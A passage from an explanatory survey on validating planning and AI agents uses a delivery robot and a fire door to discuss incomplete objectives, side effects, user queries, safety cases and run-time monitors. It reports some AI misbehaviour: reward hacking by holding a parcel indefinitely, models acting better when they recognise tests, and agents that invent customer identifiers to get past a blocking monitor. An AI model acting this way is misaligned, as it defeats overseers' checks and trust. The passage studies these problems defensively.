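| Limit of authority | The robot must not take the key without permission | No general construct |

Other operators require something to happen at some point in the plan, at most once, or before something else. A preference is a condition that a plan may violate at a price. In the two-parcel task, suppose the planner has to end with the door closed and minimises

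number of actions + w × (1 if the plan breaks the manager's rule, otherwise 0).

The plan that breaks the rule costs 15 + w and the one that follows it costs 19, so the planner follows the rule if w is more than 4. But the manager may not know what w should be.

Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied the common case in which some condition must stay false throughout the plan. The simplest method discards every state in which the condition is true. They also had the planner learn during its search which states inevitably lead to the condition, so it could abandon them earlier. They reported that their techniques often worked better than the simple method. These methods help a planner obey a condition that someone has written down.

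An engineer can partly write a limit of authority into the domain model, for example by making "the caretaker has agreed" a precondition of opening the drawer. As with the manager's rule, something other than the model must then enforce it. The engineer would also have to identify every action that needs permission and who can give it.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

In the six-action plan, the omission saves one action and leaves one door open. The damage can be larger if an agent keeps improving a score instead of stopping when it reaches a goal. Suppose parcels arrive in A all day and the manager asks the robot to deliver as many as possible. With the door permanently open, each delivery and return takes eight actions. Following the rule adds four, because the robot has to open and close the door in each direction. In 480 actions, the robot can deliver about 60 parcels if it leaves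 the door open, or 40 if it follows the rule.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, set out when such an omission must eventually do more harm than good. They describe the world by L attributes that a person values, and make these assumptions:

- The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes share limited resources. The possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, increasing one attribute means reducing another.
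- The agent's objective, the proxy, depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
- The agent moves through possible states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps rising without limit.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

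Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with two units each of revenue and engagement quality and six each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Some resources are unused, so the system can first improve the proxy without reducing anything. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being. If it keeps the two attributes in each pair equal, it passes through the best possible state, with five units of each attribute and a total of 20. The proxy can still rise from there, so the system continues until it has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. The total is then about 14.1, lower than the initial 16.

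Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in one state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. The possible states with utility of at least u must form a bounded, closed set for every u, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. And at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The proof takes three steps:

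1. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Among the possible states that are at least this good, one has the highest proxy score. Call that score P.
2. From that state, reduce an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. The new state is possible, and its score is higher than P.
3. The agent is heading for the highest score available, so it will eventually exceed P. Every state with a score above P has a utility below u.

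The proof does not depend on the agent's search method or on any wish to do harm, but its assumptions often fail for a planning agent. A planner with an ordinary goal stops once it has a plan. If the door closes by itself, a fast delivery does not require leaving it open. A weak optimiser may also stop long before the total starts to fall, and the theorem gives no estimate of when the fall begins.

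The harm also depends on how low each attribute can fall. In the content example, the loss ends at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. If the system had started with one unit of each attribute, a total of 4, optimising the same incomplete proxy would have been a great improvement. The result is a reason to worry about strong optimisation of a fixed objective, particularly if something omitted can get very bad, but it does not show that every incomplete goal is harmful.

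*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for one example world, that rewarding an intermediate step even slightly can make an agent stay there for good. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for each delivery and a new parcel arrives every 50 steps. To encourage pick-ups, an engineer adds 5 points for each step on which the robot carries a parcel. If each delivery takes five steps of carrying, a robot that delivers every parcel earns 125 points in 50 steps, or 2.5 per step, while one that picks up a parcel and never puts it down earns 5 per step.

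Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies, one of which is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility, but they acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the person includes the attributes for which a small increase adds the most utility for the resources it uses. In the content example, revenue and engagement quality are the right choice at the start, when there are two units of each and six of each of the others, but not once all four reach five. Changing the proxy guarantees improvement if the person does it often enough and the agent never wastes resources. If the agent could waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and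 the only safe instruction would be to switch it off at once.

In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. But at each stage the person has to know how much every attribute matters, including well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on another remedy, limiting how strongly a system optimises.

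### Why more testing does not find the omission

Two managers have identical buildings and identical robots. One needs the fire door shut, but the other doesn't care about hers, which no longer has any safety function. Both write the goal "parcel 1 in D".

An engineer who tests both robots against this goal gets the same results. VAL accepts the same plans, a model checker finds the same counterexamples, and a proof for one robot also holds for the other. The engineer cannot learn from these results which manager needs the door shut. Running all 8,448 tasks instead of a sample would not change this, nor would a perfect domain model. Comparison with a reference planner would even count against the robot that closes the door, because the goal does not require that action.

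To find what the goal omits, the engineer needs information from outside the goal. Researchers have tried using the state of the world before the agent acted, the plans of others acting in the same world, the user's answers to questions, and the user's reaction to a plan.

### Changing as little as possible

An agent that does not know what people care about could try to leave the world as it found it. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), define a fluent side effect as any fact that differs between the start and the end of a plan although the goal did not ask for the change. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change.) If the model has a single fact for whether the door is open, the six-action plan has four such effects:

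- The robot is no longer in A.
- The robot is in D.
- Parcel 1 is no longer in A.
- The door is open.

To minimise these effects with an ordinary planner, Klassen and colleagues add extra actions to the planning task. Once the plan reaches the original goal, a special action ends the robot's part. The plan must then include one more action for each fact that the goal does not mention, with a penalty of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. A plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects.

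For the delivery robot, the shortest such plan has ten actions. After delivering the parcel, the robot returns to B, closes the door and goes back to A, so the only side effect is that parcel 1 has left A. The door ends up shut even though the manager never mentioned it. But it is open while the robot is in D, which the method allows because it compares only the first and last states. The robot also makes three extra moves to return to A, which the manager may not care about. If the door had been open before the delivery, closing it would count as a side effect, so the method would leave the hazard in place.

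Counting every changed fact treats harmless and harmful changes alike, so Klassen and colleagues also consider how a plan affects agents that act after it. A goal side effect occurs if another agent could achieve a goal before the plan but not after it. A policy side effect occurs if that agent's way of achieving the goal no longer works, even though another way might.

An open fire door is a policy side effect if the manager's plan was to do nothing. Before the delivery, that plan was enough to have the door shut, but now it isn't. The open door is not a goal side effect, because he can still walk over and close it.

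They illustrate the definitions with a robot truck that spills oil on every cell it crosses, so animals can no longer enter those cells. If the truck drives straight to a factory, it cuts off a beaver and a raccoon from all three places they might want to reach. The truck can also clean up to three cells. With a better route and some cleaning, it leaves two of the three places reachable, although the raccoon has to take a different route than it had planned.

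The experiments covered this problem and nine others adapted from standard planning domains, plus two copies of one problem with irrelevant objects added. The totals below exclude the copies.

| What the planner minimised | Other agents' plans blocked, out of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects considered | 40 | 6 |
| Changed facts | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | 11 | Not reported |
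| Blocked goals | Not reported | 1 |

Minimising changed facts was a poor way to protect other agents. In the oil problem, it reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but blocked just as many goals. In one problem about painting floor tiles, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Protecting specific plans or goals worked much better but made planning take at least ten times as long.

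Those totals count only the plans and goals that the researchers listed. Someone has to notice that the manager relies on the door staying shut and add this to the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals could make unlisted ones harder to achieve. The domain model must also be able to represent the harm. If it has no fact for a crushed parcel, it won't show that a plan crushes one.

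Larger planning models might help an agent find side effects that its goal leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect planners to increasingly use models learned from data, with many more facts and actions. Users would find it harder to think of everything a plan might change, but the planner could detect changes they had missed. The agent can then ask whether anyone minds a particular change.

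### Asking which changes are allowed

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent sort the features of its environment into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says it may change them. This comes closer to a limit on the agent's authority than the other methods do, because the agent needs explicit permission for each kind of change.

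Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes or walking around them, and all of these require opening a particular door. The building also has a third box and another door, but no optimal route would change either of them, whatever the user said, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them.

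The agent finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first assumes it may change everything, and gets the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which makes the door and one of the boxes relevant, and continues until no new features appear. The four relevant features in this example have 16 subsets that might be locked, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them because it has already found the best plan for them.

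If the agent may ask only one question, it chooses the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not asking a different question. Suppose the delivery robot has a permitted route of 20 actions, a route of 10 that crosses a carpet, and a route of 6 that goes through a door. It does not know whether it may dirty the carpet or open the door. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that it may not open the door but could have crossed the carpet, so it takes 20 actions instead of 10, a regret of 10. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not dirty the carpet but could have opened the door, so it takes 20 actions instead of 6, a regret of 14. It should therefore ask about the door.

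In the building with four rooms in a row, the robot cannot deliver parcel 1 without changing the door. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, addresses this case. When the agent knows of no safe way to do the task, it asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe way or proves that none exists.

The robot would therefore ask the manager whether it may change the door. The manager says yes because the robot has to open it, but this also gives the robot permission to leave it open. The 2018 paper notes that a user might want to restrict a feature to certain values or allow a change only under certain conditions, but it mostly assumes that each feature is either free or locked. Asking "May I leave the door open when I go?" would have worked, but only if somebody had designed the agent to distinguish leaving a door open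 from opening it.

The user also has to foresee the consequences. In the paper's opening example, an agent that leaves doors open lets the cat escape, so a user who is asked about doors has to remember that the cat could get out.

### When the user imagines a different building

People may omit a condition because they believe it will hold anyway. Many fire doors close by themselves, and the manager may think this one does. He would then not think to mention the door, and he would answer "yes" if the robot asked whether a parcel in D was all he wanted.

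In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) study this kind of misunderstanding. They call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves it in the agent's model but does not achieve everything the user wants. By this definition, "parcel 1 in D" is misaligned because of the six-action plan. In their example, a user asks for tea and the robot makes it with stale leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. They note that users would never think to specify that tea needs water, since users cannot imagine making tea without it.

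Their method uses a plan that the user suggests, even if the agent cannot carry it out. The tea drinker might tell the robot to fetch a ladder and take the good leaves from the top shelf. The robot cannot climb ladders. But if it knows how the user believes it works, it can simulate the suggestion in the user's model and see what the user expects at the end. The user's true goal must be among the facts that hold in that final state. The method then proceeds as follows:

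1. If the agent can achieve all of those facts in its own model, it does so and asks nothing.
2. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, for example whether the user cares that it used a ladder. It gives priority to facts that would explain why the suggested plan was longer than the stated goal required. Fetching a ladder makes no sense if any tea leaves will do.
3. It stops when it has a plan for everything the user might still want, or when the user wants something impossible.

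This works well for the delivery. The manager suggests the six-action plan. In his model, the door closes behind the robot, so the plan ends with parcel 1 in D and the door shut. In the robot's model, the same six actions would leave the door open, but a seven-action plan reaches exactly the manager's final state. The robot chooses that plan without asking anything.

However, the robot must know that the manager believes the door closes by itself. If it assumes the manager's model matches its own, it will conclude that he expects the door to be open at the end. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent has the user's model and that the user answers every question correctly.

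They tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. They removed one condition at random from each goal, and created each user's mistaken model by deleting preconditions and effects from the real one. In 13 problems the agent needed no questions, including one where it might have had to ask about 69 facts. The method did less well on the other problems. One took an average of 29.3 questions out of a possible 55, which is more than most people would answer about a delivery. In Blocksworld, the method saved at most about one question in six. Real users' mistakes may also be more systematic than random deletions.

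*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the approach to agents that maximise a reward, and shows why looking for the user's "true" reward function can be futile. Suppose an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the user has mixed them up. Any reward that makes the agent press the safe switch looks wrong to the user, who believes that switch leads to the unsafe state, so no single reward function produces the desired result in both the user's model and the agent's.

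The user expects the agent to reach or avoid certain states, and the agent can carry this expectation over from one model to the other. The paper represents it as limits on how often the agent visits those states. Under the manager's rule, for example, the agent should never visit a state in which the door is open and the robot is in A or D. However, the user may not report such an expectation, especially if it concerns something they believe cannot happen.

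### Showing people plans

A manager who didn't think of the door when writing the goal may notice it when he reads the six-action plan, in which the robot opens the door, goes through it and carries on to D without closing it. He can recognise that this plan is unacceptable without having listed every requirement in advance. His reaction also distinguishes the two managers, since only the one who needs the door shut will object.

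*Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, 2024) studies a planning process based on users' reactions to plans. In oversubscription planning, the agent cannot achieve all its goals within its budget. The user chooses some goals to enforce, and the system produces a plan that meets them. The user can then ask why the plan misses another goal, and the system lists the goals the user would have to give up to achieve it. The user can then revise the choice and try again.

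Suppose the robot's battery allows 14 actions, and the manager would like parcels 1 and 2 in D and the door closed at the end. The first plan delivers both parcels but leaves the door open. When he asks why, the system shows that doing all three would take 15 actions. The robot can do any two of them. The manager can now choose between delivering the second parcel and closing the door without first having to set a value for w.

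The explanations rely on minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan within the budget can achieve together, though dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. Here the only such set contains all three goals. Finding these sets exactly requires searching an enormous number of plans, so Eifler and colleagues consider only plans close to a learned policy, for example those that depart from it at most three times. This restricted search can find conflicts that do not exist, because a plan further from the policy might achieve all the goals, but it never classifies an impossible combination as possible.

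They tested the approach on 12 domains, including the unloading of Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. Within two minutes, the version that counts departures from the policy found plans for an average of 15% more tasks than a standard planner. On many tasks too large for an exact analysis, it also recognised more of the achievable combinations of goals than an ordinary search with the same time limit. These experiments measured computation and did not involve users, so they do not show how often people notice a missing goal. The paper does mention a survey in which users found such explanations helpful for the Beluga problem.

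The conflict explanations also cover only goals on the list. If shutting the door is not listed, the system will never report that it conflicts with anything. The manager has to notice the omission in the sample plan, and a missing action is easy to overlook in a long plan. The system could show a list of side effects next to the plan. The six-action plan makes four changes beyond its goal, and the manager would easily notice "the door is open" among them.

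The number of plans people need to see depends on how often the omission affects a plan. If the manager looks at shortest plans from randomly chosen starting states, 89% of them will end with the door open, so he will probably see the problem in the first one. If an omission affects only one plan in a hundred, 20 random plans have an 18% chance of including an example, and he must still recognise it. Deliberately varying the plans, for instance by starting with parcels in every room, could raise that chance. Once the manager objects to the open door, the engineer can add a closed door to the goal, and the tests and proofs can then check for it.

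## What validation would have to establish

Once the delivery robot's goal requires a closed door and the manager's rule is written down, an engineer can prove some things about the robot, measure others and ask people about the rest. Whether the manager should let the robot work unattended depends on all of these results.

### The whole claim

A complete validation claim might be: "In this building, during office hours, at least 98% of the deliveries the robot makes with version 12 of its software are acceptable to the manager, the fire officer and the tenants. The evidence supports this with 95% confidence."

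Each part of the claim limits what counts as evidence for or against it. Without the operating conditions, tests in one building would count as evidence for every other building. Without the version number, tests run before the agent was retrained would still count afterwards. If the claim did not name the people concerned, "acceptable" might mean only "accepted by VAL". Without a failure rate, a single bad delivery would refute the claim.

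Someone who makes this claim has to show five things.

| What to show | Evidence that could support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The people concerned accept the success criterion | They judge a mixture of good and bad runs, and their verdicts match the criterion's | The fire officer rejects a run that meets the criterion |
| The domain model covers what can happen | Recorded runs contain no step that the model rules out | A recording shows the door springing open |
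| The requirements omit nothing important | People who did not write them review them, along with sample plans and their side effects | A tenant complains about something nobody listed |
| The results extend to untried situations | A proof covers every state, or the test cases are a random sample of real use | Parcels start to arrive in a different room |
| The evidence still applies after a change | A record shows which results depend on which parts of the system | A supplier updates the language model without notice |

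The people concerned may want different things. A tenant in D wants her parcels quickly, the fire officer wants the door shut within 30 seconds, and the caretaker wants the robot to keep out of his drawer. The manager can settle these conflicts, but if nobody else has seen a criterion, it shows only what he accepts.

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many omissions they have missed by using a method that software inspectors borrowed from ecologists who count wild animals. Suppose two people review the robot's requirements separately. One finds eight omissions, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's eight. If she also found half of all the omissions, there are 12 in total. Together the reviewers found ten, so about two remain. But the estimate will be too low if both tend to notice the same things, and neither will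 list a danger that people in their profession never consider.

Some tools calculate how much of the input space leads to a violation, including situations that no test has tried. ProVe, which Mazouni and colleagues describe in their review, splits a neural network's possible inputs into regions until the network's choice in each one is unambiguous. It then reports the share of the input space in which the network breaks a given rule. The neural network that leaves the fire door open only when it is in C with parcel 2 does so in 16 of the 896 states, or 1.8%. To get a failure rate from this share, a tester also has to know how often each state occurs in real use.

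Statistical model checking simulates the policy many times in a formal model and estimates the probability of a violation, with a margin of error. The margin accounts for error from the limited number of simulations, but not for mistakes in the model.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the manager has had the faulty latch replaced, and a governor now stops the robot from leaving for A or D while the door is open. A proof shows that the manager's rule holds in every state the model can reach. In the building, the new latch could still release after the robot has gone, the door sensor could report "closed" when the door is open, or the robot could drop the parcel. The engineer tests each of these under representative conditions and sees no failures. By the 3/n rule, the results are:

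| Failure | Trials without a failure | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The latch releases | 300 closings | 1% |
| The sensor is wrong | 600 readings | 0.5% |
| The robot drops the parcel | 3,000 deliveries | 0.1% |

To combine the bounds, the engineer can use the union bound. For any failures F₁, …, F_k,

P(F₁ or … or F_k) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(F_k).

The sum counts a delivery with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low, whether or not the failures are independent. If each delivery involves one latch closing and one reading, at most 1.6% of deliveries fail in one of these ways. For a job with three closings, such as taking two parcels from A to D under the manager's rule, the sum must include the latch's 1% three times.

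The chances that the bounds are wrong add up in the same way. A method with 95% confidence gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time, so at least one of three such bounds could be wrong up to 15% of the time. The engineer can therefore claim the 1.6% total with only 85% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs about 98.3% confidence. The 3 in the 3/n rule then becomes 4.1, and the total rises to 2.2%, above the manager's 2% limit.

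More testing could lower the total, but mainly where the evidence is weakest. Another 300 latch closings without a failure would reduce the total to 1.5%, while another 27,000 deliveries without a dropped parcel would still leave it just above 2%.

The total does not include the risk that a requirement is missing from the list. If the manager thinks there is a one in ten chance that the list omits something that would make ordinary deliveries unacceptable, that is far larger than the 2.2%. The one in ten is his judgement rather than a measurement, and testing the latch will not reduce it. The proof adds nothing to the total as long as the model covers what can happen, but any doubt about the model must be added too.

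### Rechecking after a change

Changes to a robot can make earlier test results out of date, but repeating every test after every change would take too long. A workable rule is to record what each result depends on and obtain the result again when any of those things changes.

| Change | Results that still apply | Results to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the policy | The governor's proof, the latch and sensor tests | The delivery success rate, human verdicts on its runs |
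| The manager fits a new latch | The governor's proof, the sensor test | The latch test |
| Parcels now arrive in B instead of A | Proofs that cover every starting state | Any failure rate measured on deliveries from A |
| The fire regulations change | The latch and sensor tests | Agreement on the criterion, and every result that used the old one |

These entries also depend on assumptions. For example, if a retrained policy makes the robot push the door harder, the old latch test no longer represents normal use.

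After a failure, developers often test the repaired system on the cases that went wrong. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after a model that worked for long periods had misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused the model's use, added a monitor and replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the rest low in severity. This is good evidence that the monitor works on known problems, but it does not show how often the model will misbehave in new environments.

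### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries organise such evidence in a document called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They write from a safety assurance standpoint and criticise how AI alignment researchers have approached safety cases so far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case does not have to show zero risk.

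A safety case for the robot could have these parts:

- **Claim.** The robot leaves the fire door open in at most 2% of deliveries.
- **Argument.** The governor prevents the robot from leaving while the sensor shows an open door. The door can therefore stay open only if the sensor is wrong or the latch releases later, and both are rare.
- **Evidence.** The proof about the governor, the 300 closings and the 600 sensor readings.
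- **Defeaters.** Reasons to doubt the claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut the evidence for it. Suppose an engineer closes a door 300 times and concludes that its latch will keep it shut. If the caretaker keeps finding the door open in the mornings, that rebuts the claim. The evidence is undercut if the engineer did all the closings in summer and the door swells in winter. The latch may still work in winter, but the test doesn't show that it does. The engineer can answer this by repeating the test in winter or by limiting the claim to summer.

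*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways developers could argue that advanced AI is safe. They may argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or, failing that, that the system is trustworthy despite its abilities. For much more powerful systems, they may defer to AI advisors that have proved credible. The first argument applies to a robot that cannot reach the caretaker's drawer to take the key, and the second applies if the robot's governor blocks the attempt. Only the third argument requires understanding how the robot makes its choices.

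In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which they train their most capable models by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

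The proposal includes a search for defeaters. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect at once, which is a stricter rule for rechecking than most software projects have.

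The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the failure rates measured in testing would not represent real use.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. One of his worries is that they enumerate risks. Like the robot's list of requirements, a list of risks covers only what somebody thought of. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This would give earlier warning, since attempts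 are likely to be more common than successes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and it judges whether several layers of protection are together sufficient.

Backup layers combine differently from the robot's three failures, because harm occurs only if every layer fails. Suppose the robot's governor and an alarm that calls the caretaker each miss an open door 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both will miss it only 0.01% of the time. But if both use the same faulty sensor, they will fail together, and the second layer adds no protection. Without evidence that the layers are independent, the engineer can claim only that the combination is at least as reliable as its best layer.

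### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set a more demanding standard. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
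- A verifier provides a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the delivery robot, the domain model is the world model, the manager's rule is the specification, and a model checker or Lean can act as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues consider far more capable systems, whose effects could reach well beyond one building. Their world models can include probabilities, as well as uncertainty about which description of the world is right.

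Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees of this kind will not be available for the most worrying threats. Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world depends on how well a model describes that world. In his view, threats involving biology or human behaviour are too complex to model accurately, and nobody could collect detailed enough data about the starting conditions. He doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time. He also objects that people who have to trust a machine they didn't build could recheck its proof, but would also have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matches the proof's description.

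The framework's definition partly accounts for this objection, since it makes the proof relative to the world model. Its supporters can also reply that a model used for safety only has to include everything that can happen. The robot's model does this for the faulty latch once "close the door" has two possible outcomes. Developers can restrict an agent to a setting where they can build such a model, and use a monitor like ModelPlex to stop the agent when events don't match the model.

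These replies are convincing for the fire door, but less so for an agent that writes messages to people. A model that allows every possible human reaction will include disastrous ones, so the verifier would have to reject almost every message. For it to approve any useful messages, the developers would have to exclude some reactions from the model, and the guarantee would depend on those exclusions being correct.

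Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is below one in a billion according to the model, but the developers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. By the union bound, their limit on the probability of harm is then about 1%. A tighter proof would not lower that limit noticeably, but better evidence for the model could.

### Current practice with language-model agents

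None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed comes close to guaranteeing a whole task in an open-ended setting. They found that existing verified systems handle plans of about five to 30 actions, whereas a realistic programming task may need hundreds. The robot's two-parcel job, with 19 actions, would be typical of the plans these systems handle.

Some developers check an agent's workflow before it runs. The tool AgentProof represents the workflow as a graph of steps and can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes for faults in less than a second. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. But AgentProof needs the whole graph in advance, and most deployed agents choose their next action only after seeing the result of the last one.

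Run-time enforcement works with such agents because it checks each action as it comes up. In one study, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds to check each rule. Dantas and colleagues compared the overhead of six enforcement systems, and only AgentSpec had a published figure in milliseconds for rule checking. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production, reduced the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%.

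It seems to matter a great deal what an agent can do after a monitor blocks it. In the customer-service study where monitoring blocked 94% of unsafe actions but left few tasks safely completed, the agents were two fairly small open-weight models. When the monitor blocked them, they invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. The monitor blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept trying others until the task was stuck.

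The Agent-C system generates a compliant tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models and methods, so they do not prove that substitution is better than blocking. The fire-door governor has a similar advantage, since a robot that is not allowed to leave can always close the door first.

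Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents rarely see blocked actions in training, and so make more mistakes after being blocked. If each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T² instead of T, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the mistakes. No study in their review tests this explanation.

One recommendation is to judge enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. A robot that never moves would score zero because it completes no tasks. The recommended choice is the system with the highest score among those that are fast enough and can express enough of the necessary rules. None of the studies consistently reports safe success rate, speed and the range of rules the system can express for the same tasks.

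These findings may change quickly. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine principal findings the lowest rating on GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research. This rating means that the true figures are likely to differ substantially from those reported. Their search also missed ten suitable studies, which three of them found when they repeated it in September 2026 to check its consistency.

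### How much certainty to ask for

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove a numerical limit on harm. Jilk's computability argument rules out a verifier that works for every agent, and Jilk would remove the language of certainty from discussions of general AI's safety. A third option is to accept statistical claims that apply under stated conditions, and to monitor the system in use.

When even one failure would be intolerable, seeking a guarantee is valuable because a proof can rule out a dangerous action before any agent has tried it. Testing can only estimate how often the action occurs, and for very rare failures it takes too long to be feasible. Trying to prove a guarantee also forces developers to write down their assumptions, so others can challenge them. But a very low failure probability can make people overconfident if they forget that it depends on a model.

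Jilk's position guards against that mistake. A manager who hears that his robot is "verified safe" may stop checking the fire door. But he can estimate failure rates without claiming certainty. The caretaker sometimes leaves the door open too, so to decide whether the robot would do better, the manager needs to estimate how often each of them does it. Jilk's own proposal for a governor also relies on proofs, although they cover which actions are permitted, not what happens in the world.

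For the delivery robot, statistical claims combined with monitoring are probably enough. An engineer can collect 300 closings in a few days, someone can shut a door the robot leaves open, and each failure improves the estimate. The method is much weaker for an agent that can act faster than people can respond, or whose first serious mistake cannot be undone. Monitoring would then record the harm without preventing it, and there would be too few failures to learn from.

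A proof would be the natural alternative for such an agent, but according to Dantas and colleagues, nobody has achieved one for long, open-ended tasks. Without a proof, the easiest claim to support may be about what the agent is unable to do, which is the type of claim Clymer and colleagues list first. For example, if nobody can predict how the robot would use the caretaker's key, the caretaker can withhold it.
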